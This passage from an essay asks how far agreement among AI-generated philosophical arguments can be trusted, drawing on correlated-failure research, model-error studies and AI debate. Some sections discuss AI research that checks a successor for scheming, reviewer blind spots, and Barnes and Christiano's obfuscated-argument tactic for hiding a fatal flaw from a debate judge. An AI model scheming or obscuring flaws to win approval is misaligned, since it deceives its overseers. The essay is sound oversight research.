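The first part is the rate of joint failure expected if the programs fail independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Unless all inputs are equally hard, the variance is above zero and the programs will fail together more often than that rate, even if their authors worked separately.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under varying conditions. Suppose each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time rather than 25%.

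The effect is much stronger when difficulty varies more. Suppose philosophers give the wrong answer 1% of the time on nine questions out of ten, and 50% of the time on the tenth. Two philosophers working separately will then both be wrong on about 2.5% of questions, seven times the 0.35% we would expect if their errors were independent.

Engineers who ignored this could badly underestimate how many versions they needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the goal is a system that fails on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs are enough if they fail independently, but it takes 17 with a plausible spread of difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee had to assume because nobody had measured one.

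Adding programs can even make a panel less reliable. If more than half the population of programs would fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to fail on it. In another of their examples, reliability peaks at seven programs and then declines. The philosophical counterpart of an input on which most programs fail would be a question on which most people share a false intuition.

### How much ten derivations are worth

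A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many independent judges a correlated group is worth. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit it to Leslie Kish's work of 1965 and apply it to language models. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then n judges count as

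n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. With correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is what a smaller number of independent judges would give.

| Correlation ρ | 5 derivations | 10 derivations | 100 derivations | Upper limit |
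|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, ten derivations count as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above 2. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred derivations count as fewer than ten.

The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only a guide for yes-or-no answers. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe the problem, because the tendency to fail together varies from one input to the next. It is also unclear how to measure ρ in philosophy. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they had a trusted program for comparison. Philosophers can observe how often derivations agree, but not whether they agree because they are all reliable or because they all make the same mistake. Some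 earlier experiments on N-version programming had the same weakness. The experimenters treated outputs as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have detected a shared error.

Even with an answer key, tests may not be enough when the stakes are very high. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

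### Five derivations with a premise in common

One question about personal identity is whether a person survives if a machine scans them, destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and five derivations all conclude that the person survives. Each derivation is 70% reliable, meaning it reaches the correct answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct.

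If the derivations are independent, the chance that all five reach "survives" is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168 when that conclusion is true and 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002 when it is false. Starting from even odds, five such results make the conclusion 98.6% likely.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that all five rest on a shared premise, for instance that a person is nothing more than a pattern of memories and character. Suppose also that a shared premise of this kind would yield "survives" half the time, whatever the truth. The other 70% of the time, the derivations are independent as before. The chance of five agreeing answers is then

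- 0.7 × 0.168 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.268 if the person survives, and
- 0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.152 if the person does not.

The conclusion is now only 0.268 / (0.268 + 0.152) ≈ 64% likely. A single derivation would have given the same 64%, so the other four added no evidence.

This happens because five independent derivations of this quality would rarely all agree, whereas five that rest on one premise always do. Their agreement therefore raises the chance that they share a premise from 30% to about 72%. Agreement among more derivations makes the conclusion less likely. If ten out of ten reached "survives", that conclusion would be only 53% likely, because they would almost certainly share a premise.

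Looking for the shared premise would help much more. If someone compared the five derivations and reduced the chance of a common premise from 30% to 5%, the conclusion would be 87% likely. This comparison takes philosophical skill, and a premise that everyone finds obvious may not appear in any of the derivations. But comparing the derivations is easier than deciding whether the premise is true.

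Knight and Leveson similarly thought that relying on chance to make programs diverse might not be effective. They noted that hardware designers look for ways components could fail together and change the design to prevent them. A philosopher could likewise ask for a derivation that doesn't assume the memory-and-character view, and see whether it reaches the same answer.

Disagreement is informative even when errors are correlated, because if two derivations reach incompatible conclusions, at least one of them is unsound. When the two Swedish signalling programs gave different results, the signals turned red.

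## What agreement among language models shows

The 27 programs failed together even though the students who wrote them had worked separately. Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. Several research groups have measured how alike the models' answers and mistakes are. Their results matter for any plan to ask several AI systems a philosophical question and trust the answer they share.

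### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so their overall agreement is weak evidence of shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used records from two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. A Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

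Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but accuracy made a bigger difference. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers 13 or 14 points more often, regardless of who made them. So the models people would most want to consult make the most similar mistakes.

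Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness when they make the same mistakes more often. Suppose two models each answer 40% of some hard four-option questions correctly, and one being right doesn't change the chance that the other is. Both are right on 16% of the questions and both are wrong on 36%. If they choose the same wrong answer a third of the time when both are wrong, they share a wrong answer on 12% of the questions, and an answer they agree on is 57% likely to be correct. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is only 43% likely to be correct, barely better than either model alone.

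The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how unusual the models' agreement is. Test writers include wrong options that tempt people, so two people who both missed a question would also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time, but Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the agreement, because accurate models that agreed on the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. The statistic measures how often models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and leaves out how often both are wrong. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a person survives being copied, has only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong will agree.

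Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers, as developers sometimes do when they have no real answer key. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own were mistaken. The same problem could affect Bentham's Bulldog's plan to have each generation of AI systems grade a better one, although the graders in that plan would assess reasoning and not just compare answers.

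### Voting without an answer key

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful when no program can check the answers. They put 335 yes-or-no questions to five models that anyone can download. The questions covered general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how random its output is. Pooling the five models gave 125 votes per question at each temperature.

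The team combined the votes in five ways. The first four were the majority answer, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, and a vote weighted by how popular the models expected each answer to be. The fifth, called Surprisingly Popular, chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say "yes", but on average they expect 92% to say it. "No" then has 20% of the votes where people expected 8%, so the rule correctly chooses "no". The rule works when a minority knows the truth and also knows that most people don't.

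No rule reliably beat a single answer from a single model. On the forecasting questions, all five did about as well as a coin toss. On the factual questions, a majority vote raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% and left another's at 80%. The worst results came on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, where the models averaged between 10% and 28%. On those questions, the opposite of the Surprisingly Popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam's makers had removed questions that leading models could already answer, so scores worse than guessing are less worrying than they would otherwise be.

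Asking one model the same question many times may not make its answers more accurate. If a model gets one question right in 70% of its attempts and another in 30%, a single attempt at each is right half the time on average. A majority vote over 25 attempts will almost certainly be right about the first question and wrong about the second, so voting makes the answers more consistent but no more accurate. Raising the temperature did little to change this, since the most common answer switched in only 2.9% of cases.

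Voting has worked better in mathematics, where correct answers match and wrong ones can vary widely. Even there, when several models missed a question in one set of problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and had the models choose A, B, C or D after reading each one. These questions have no right answer, and the team's measure of agreement corrects for a general tendency to choose one letter. Some pairs of models still made correlated choices, with coefficients as high as 0.35. The team attributes this to biases from similar designs and training. The result suggests that models can agree without sharing any belief about the subject, though choosing a letter after reading gibberish is very different from weighing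 an argument.

All these questions were multiple choice, so the results may not apply to open-ended philosophical argument. Models writing freely can go wrong in more ways, so they might make the same error less often, and a reader can also compare their reasoning. But many philosophical disputes are between a handful of well-known positions, and models that have learned from the same literature may favour the same ones.

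### Judgments with no correct answer

In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) studied the more open judgment of which sentences in a document matter most. They collected 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes on 120 web documents, and asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank each document's sentences by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, where each reader or model picked 14, two readers shared about four picks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, shared almost nine.

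Part of this overlap arises because readers and models both favour sentences in certain positions. Two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than position and length would predict, and the two models shared 2.8 more. Those two models were an unusually close pair. The median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did, and the smallest models agreed no more than readers. Agreement was highest among the newest models, but these were also more often the large commercial ones, so the study does not show which difference matters.

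The models had instructions and the readers had none, which may account for some of the gap. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also compared each model's top choices with a random selection from each reader's highlights. When they treated models and readers the same way, the gap between the two leading models and the readers halved. Both researchers work for the company that runs the highlighting site. The finding is still relevant to philosophy because anyone writing an argument must first decide which considerations matter, and models that pick out the same considerations will tend to write similar arguments.

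How much convergence a study finds depends heavily on what it compares. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Four of the five had also worked on the voting experiment, so they had no obvious reason to play down similarities between models. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90% used the river, but only 3% involved weaving, and many other images appeared occasionally.

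The re-analysis also found a weakness in how the original study measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the study claimed. Neither team had a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but dropped it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

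In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) started from a survey in which over 500 physicists and philosophers of science had assessed 30 statements about scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it really is. One statement was "Electrons exist." They then had a language model impersonate each participant, using information about that person's background and beliefs, and complete the same questionnaire. The impersonators' average views were within a few percent of the humans', though slightly less realist and considerably more coherent.

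A set of philosophical views can be coherent and still be wrong. The model may also have left out tensions that real people's views contain. The survey cannot show whether different models share errors, because one model played every part and nobody has established whether scientific realism is true.

### Models in discussion

Letting models talk to each other can produce agreement without accuracy. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) re-ran 100 recorded group discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Copies of one model replaced the participants, each starting from the answer a real person had given before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the AI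 groups in ordinary chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before it replies.

Shao then changed the letters and numbers on the cards to words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the model could not rely on the famous answer. Nearly all the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74% of them settled on a wrong answer. Conversation was not the main cause of agreement in this mode, since 91% of the groups agreed on the original puzzle even when the agents could not see each other's messages.

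*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports that mixed groups of language models gave more accurate answers after discussion than a simple average of their initial answers. Each group had three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which exchanged short messages and tried to reach a consensus. The groups estimated the number of discs in a jar, judged 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup. For the jar, discussion reduced the squared error by about 16%. Groups made of three copies of one model, tested on the jar and the papers, gained nothing from discussion.

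Reviewing papers is the task closest to judging philosophy, but a correct answer on that task was one that matched the human reviewers' verdict. If the models had made the same mistake as the reviewers, it would have counted as a success.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Shared assumptions can also mislead people who read a large body of AI research, even if no single paper is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about safety research. An AI system might write ten papers about its successor, each giving evidence that the successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how such systems behave, and if that theory is false, all ten lose their value as evidence.

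Each paper might state this risk accurately, and the error would arise only when somebody combined them. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%. If the shared theory is true, each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result when the successor is not scheming, and a 40% chance when it is. If the theory is false, the chance is 80% either way. Ten reassuring results would reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1% if the theory were certain. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, they would reduce it only to about 9%, and another hundred such papers would hardly change it.

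Bowkis and colleagues attribute this kind of correlation to AI systems sharing weights and training data, human reviewers sharing biases, and papers reusing each other's methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are harder to see because a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, whether the first lands heads, whether the second does, and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent of each other, but together those two determine the third.

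An AI system could select the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer connections to work out. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust its selection.

The same thing could easily happen in philosophy. Ten AI papers on whether shrimp can suffer might study different evidence, such as nerves and painkillers, but all assume that processing injury in the right way is enough for an animal to feel pain.

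### Making errors less alike

Using models from different companies is the easiest remedy, but the results are mixed. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that pooling votes across model families did not reliably help. In Kim and colleagues' data, having different makers reduced agreement on wrong answers only slightly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed about three-quarters as much as GPT-5.4 agreed with a second run of itself. In the discussion experiment, however, mixed groups improved while groups of copies did not. These findings are compatible, since a second company's model can correct some of the first one's mistakes while sharing many others. Consulting it is worth the small expense, but its agreement should count for much less than an independent judgment.

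Training the models on different data might make them more independent of each other. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Splitting the available text between models would probably make each of them weaker, and any large share of it would still contain many of the same philosophical arguments. Eckhardt and Lee's result about software also implies that even models with nothing in common would tend to fail together on questions that are hard for all of them.

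An easier option is to tell models to avoid the usual answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts meant to produce more original metaphors, including one that asked each model to think of what most language models would write and then do something different. Statistical measures of variety mostly rose, but the effective number of distinct ideas went from about 3.3 to at most 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. These prompts seem to change a model's wording more reliably than its ideas.

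Forbidding a particular premise, such as the memory-and-character view of a person, is a more precise request, and a reader can check whether the model has reintroduced the premise under another name. But a model that can impersonate 500 people with different views can probably argue for almost any conclusion, so a new derivation is weak evidence. The assumptions it uses in place of the forbidden premise are more useful to examine.

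In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares derivations automatically. It breaks each answer into steps and merges steps with the same meaning, producing a tree that branches wherever the derivations diverge. At each branch point, another model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. Yang and colleagues trained this judge on cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, to make it less likely to favor the majority answer. On tests with known answers, the system was up to 5 percentage points more accurate than majority voting and up to 3 points more accurate than a model judging the answers directly.

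The system can find a correct answer only if at least one derivation contains it, and it has nothing to compare where all the derivations make the same mistake. In philosophy, derivations will often diverge at a disputed premise. A tree would show readers which premise to examine, which could save them a lot of work. But an AI judge may be no better than those readers at deciding whether the premise is true, and training the judge as Yang and colleagues did requires examples where somebody knows that the majority was wrong.

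### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, has proposed choosing AI philosophers by their record on questions whose answers people can check. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent systems to follow different rules of reasoning. The systems might differ in how much they rely on intuitions, how they weigh simplicity against fit to the data, and how they apply lessons from observation to questions that observation cannot settle. Developers would test all of them on subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performers the philosophical questions.

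The advantage of this plan is that nobody has to judge a philosophical argument to choose the systems. The differences between them would also be deliberate and known. If systems with very different rules and equally good records reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be better evidence than agreement among today's models.

The plan depends on the assumption that rules that work well on checkable questions also work well on the others. This assumption could fail for a preference for simplicity. Simple theories have often succeeded in physics, so systems that prefer them might do better on the tests. In ethics, such a system might favour the theory that only pleasure and pain matter, since it has fewer basic values than its rivals. But philosophers disagree about whether the truth in ethics is simple, and success in physics does not settle that. The tests also could not distinguish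 two systems that differ only in how much weight they give to moral intuitions, because no result in physics depends on that.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right moral view may require the right starting intuitions, which reasoning alone might not provide, but replies that a superintelligent system would presumably lack the standard human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if this method fails, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured of the answers. Removing known biases would help, but people who take scale into account can still disagree about whether equality matters for its own sake. The lack of a better method is a reason to try this one, but it does not make the answers more reliable.

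Selection could also remove the variety that the plan starts with. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the systems with the best records might do so too. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several winners, but this would add little if they all reasoned alike. Developers could preserve some variety by keeping a system with unusual rules even when it scores slightly lower.

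Developers could also test the plan's main assumption before relying on it. They could rank the systems on mathematics and physics, and see whether the ranking predicts their success at forecasting. A more demanding test would use questions that philosophers once debated and scientists later answered. Kant thought people could know without observation that space follows Euclid's geometry, and general relativity later implied that it does not. A system trained only on texts written before 1900 could consider that question without having read the answer. If the best reasoners about nineteenth-century physics also did best on such questions, Shulman's plan would be more credible. But there are few questions of this kind, and all of them turned out to be checkable, so even after a perfect score, developers would not know how well the systems reason about ethics.

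## Accepting only refutations: counterexamples and debate

Even if developers found the AI systems with the best records on checkable questions, someone would still have to decide whether to believe what those systems wrote about ethics. A less ambitious plan is to use only refutation checks and treat any argument that survives them as not yet refuted. This helps only when people can recognise a fault more easily than soundness, as they clearly sometimes can.

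### Gettier's two cases

In the mid-twentieth century, several prominent philosophers held that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) refuted this analysis in three pages with two short counterexamples.

In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because he is right only by luck.

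In the other story, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith again has a justified true belief without knowledge.

These cases are easy to check because the analysis is meant to hold in every possible case, so a single exception refutes it. The stories give all the relevant facts, and a reader can confirm in a minute that Smith meets the three conditions. The reader must then judge whether Smith knows. This takes no theory of knowledge, and nearly all philosophers give the same answer. Finding the cases was harder. Gettier quotes versions of the analysis from books published in 1956 and 1957, and thinks Plato may have considered something similar.

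The check still depends on assumptions, and Gettier stated two of them. He assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, and that they are then also justified in believing what they deduce from it. *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* points out that an older conception of knowledge ruled out the first assumption, because it required proof from self-evident premises. Someone could escape both of Gettier's cases by returning to that conception, but they would then have to deny that people know where they parked their cars.

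Gettier's paper also shows how little we learn from a refutation. Philosophers learned that one account of knowledge was wrong, and they have since proposed many replacements without agreeing on any.

### When philosophers dispute the counterexample

A well-known objection in population ethics has the same form. According to the total view, one population is better than another if it contains more total welfare. The view therefore ranks 128 billion people with lives barely worth living, at welfare 4 each, above a billion people at welfare 100 each, since the totals are 512 billion and 100 billion. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

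The arithmetic is as easy to check as Gettier's stories, but philosophers disagree about what it shows. Many take the result as a counterexample to the total view, but others, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept the result and reject the intuition against it. Nobody can picture 128 billion lives, so the feeling that they could not outweigh a billion excellent ones may come from a failure of imagination. Avoiding the result also means giving up some other plausible claim.

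Both sides can be consistent. They agree that the theory conflicts with the intuition, but deciding which to give up takes the kind of philosophical judgement that reviewers hoped to avoid by looking only for refutations.

Three types of refutation are usually cheap to check:

- a contradiction among the premises, like the one a theorem prover found in Gödel's manuscript;
- an invalid step, which a critic can expose by describing a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false;
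- a counterexample that the argument's defenders also accept as one.

Objections that a premise is false, or that a conclusion is too counterintuitive to believe, are usually open to dispute themselves. One way to identify counterexamples that are easy to check is to describe the case to the theory's defenders before telling them what the theory implies about it. If they give the same verdict as the critics, the counterexample is probably easy to check.

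An institution that rejected arguments only on the three easy-to-check grounds would rarely throw out a good argument, but it would let through any argument whose only fault is a disputed premise. The argument that shrimp deserve moral concern would pass at once, because it is valid and its premises are consistent, and an argument for the opposite conclusion might pass too.

### What surviving a critic shows

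Suppose again that 30% of the arguments an AI system submits are sound. A critic, who could be a person or another AI system, rejects 60% of the flawed arguments and mistakenly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 270 sound arguments and 280 flawed ones survive, so 49% of the surviving arguments are sound. The table shows the results when further critics with the same error rates examine the surviving arguments and make their mistakes independently.

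| | Sound arguments left | Flawed arguments left | Chance that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One critic | 270 | 280 | 49% |
| Two critics | 243 | 112 | 68% |
| Five critics | 177 | 7 | 96% |

If the second critic has exactly the same blind spots as the first, it refutes the same 450 arguments, so the chance stays at 49%. An AI developer who uses the same model for both critics may be close to this case.

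The critic's objections are much more informative than a lack of objections. Of the 450 arguments it rejects, 420 are flawed, so a rejected argument is 93% likely to be flawed. But an argument it doesn't reject is still about as likely to be flawed as sound, so someone who reads "no objections found" as approval will badly overestimate the argument.

### Planting flaws to measure a critic

The calculation requires the critic's detection rate. Philosophers have no list of the real flaws in a set of arguments, but they can estimate the rate by planting flaws and counting how many the critic finds, much as Carlsmith suggested for testing reviewers. Software engineers use the same method, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs their tests miss.

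Suppose 30% of arguments are sound, and a critic finds 90 of 100 planted flaws. If it also finds 90% of real flaws and wrongly rejects 10% of sound arguments, an argument that survives its criticism is 79% likely to be sound. But suppose only half of the real flaws resemble the planted ones, and the critic finds just 30% of the rest. It then finds 60% of real flaws overall, and a surviving argument is only 49% likely to be sound.

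Experimenters can plant only mistakes they recognise, and there are other good reasons to expect such a gap. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any a person would make, which reviewers wouldn't think to look for. In their example, an AI doing research writes a test for whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also expect errors in AI research to be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, because training rewards work that reviewers approve. A planted flaw may also be easier to find because an edited paragraph often no longer fits the text around it.

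Planted flaws also don't measure false alarms, since a critic that objected to every argument would catch every planted flaw. Measuring false alarms requires arguments known to be sound, which are hard to collect outside logic and mathematics.

The method is more useful for ruling critics out. A critic that misses half of the obvious planted flaws will probably miss subtle ones too, so developers can stop using that critic without knowing its exact detection rate.

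### How AI debate works

A critic's objection may itself be mistaken, and the reader may be unable to tell. One remedy is to let the author reply, let the critic answer the reply, and continue until the reader can decide. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this into a proposal for training AI. Their debates have the following steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
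2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The two debaters may be copies of one model that improves by debating itself. Once the model is trained, people can ask it for an answer without holding a debate.

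In one of their examples, Alice argues that someone should go on holiday to Alaska, and Bob argues for Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the arguments for each destination. If both debaters are strong, each has picked the best reply available, so the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out.

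A mathematical example shows how much this can achieve. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them, but can ask Alice how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

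Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe this power. A judge who can only check a finished answer can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Alice's claim is true if

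there is a statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a statement x₂ such that … the judge agrees with Alice.

A winning position in chess has the same pattern, and Wei Dai's comparison of philosophy to a chess game tree suggests that a good philosophical argument does too. An argument succeeds if there is an answer to every objection, to every objection to that answer, and so on.

Chess and Go have an advantage over philosophy because their games end in positions that a novice can judge without understanding any of the moves, by recognising checkmate or counting the score. Irving and colleagues' debates end when one side resigns because it believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind. In a debate about knowledge, the last statement might be that Smith doesn't know who will get the job, which almost any judge would get right. In a debate about population ethics,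 it might be that no number of drab lives could outweigh a billion excellent ones, and the outcome would then depend on the judge's intuitions.

The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether this holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues themselves thought the claim should be tested in each setting.

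### Obfuscated arguments

In the debate about primes, Bob could win because he could count the primes himself and see which half Alice had got wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a dishonest debater can often stop an opponent from finding the mistake. Their team held debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules several times to stop tricks such as evasion and ambiguity. One trick remained, which they called the obfuscated argument, where the argument contains a fatal mistake that neither debater can find.

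They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Bob uses such a test to argue that RSA-2048 has factors, and Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X and says that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to say which, he would need to know roughly where the factors are, and nobody knows how to find that out in practice. Alice can reply that some step of Bob's proof must be wrong too, but that she doesn't know which.

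Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They found arguments in physics that were harder to spot. The dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports their answer, then repeat this with another. If the answer is wrong, after many rounds they will probably have assumed several false things that together support it. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

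A judge who checks ten random steps of a hundred-step argument has only a 10% chance of finding a single wrong step. The judge can't dismiss long arguments either, because honest ones may be just as long. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, each already had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual point to favour the honest side. They concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws.

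Philosophy has had a similar puzzle since antiquity. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Repeating that step 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Everyone can see that this conclusion is false, so they know the argument contains a mistake, even though philosophers still disagree about which step is wrong. But if an AI system wrote a hundred-step argument that shrimp cannot suffer, readers might have no independent reason to suspect a mistake.

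*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each sub-claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a sub-claim and argue that his estimate is too high or too low. In the RSA example, Bob could give 50% to each of Alice's statements. Those estimates are too low to establish her conclusion. She doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't correct his estimates, and hiding a mistake from both debaters no longer helps her.

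The protocol's mathematical guarantee covers only honest arguments that are stable, meaning roughly that small errors in Bob's estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument with a hundred essential steps may not be stable. If every step is certain but Bob gives each one a probability of 99%, and treats the steps as independent, he will give the whole argument a probability of only 37%. The protocol may therefore fail to establish some true conclusions, which is a safer mistake than accepting false ones.

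The meaning of the estimates is less clear in ethics. If Alice and Bob disagree about how likely it is that only pleasure is good for its own sake, they can keep breaking the question down, but they may reach a question on which the judge has only an opinion. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, add that debate still lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

### What debate experiments have found

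Most debate experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can tell when the judges are right. The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reports five experiments with 507 participants on obscure scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. The team arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

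People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident ones, produced the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

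The improvement is real, but the judges were still unreliable, since guessing would have been right half the time. If an answer had a 30% chance of being correct, a favourable verdict from a judge who is right 57.6% of the time, whether the answer is correct or incorrect, would raise that chance only to 37%. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right more often (75%), but they gave only about a quarter of the verdicts.

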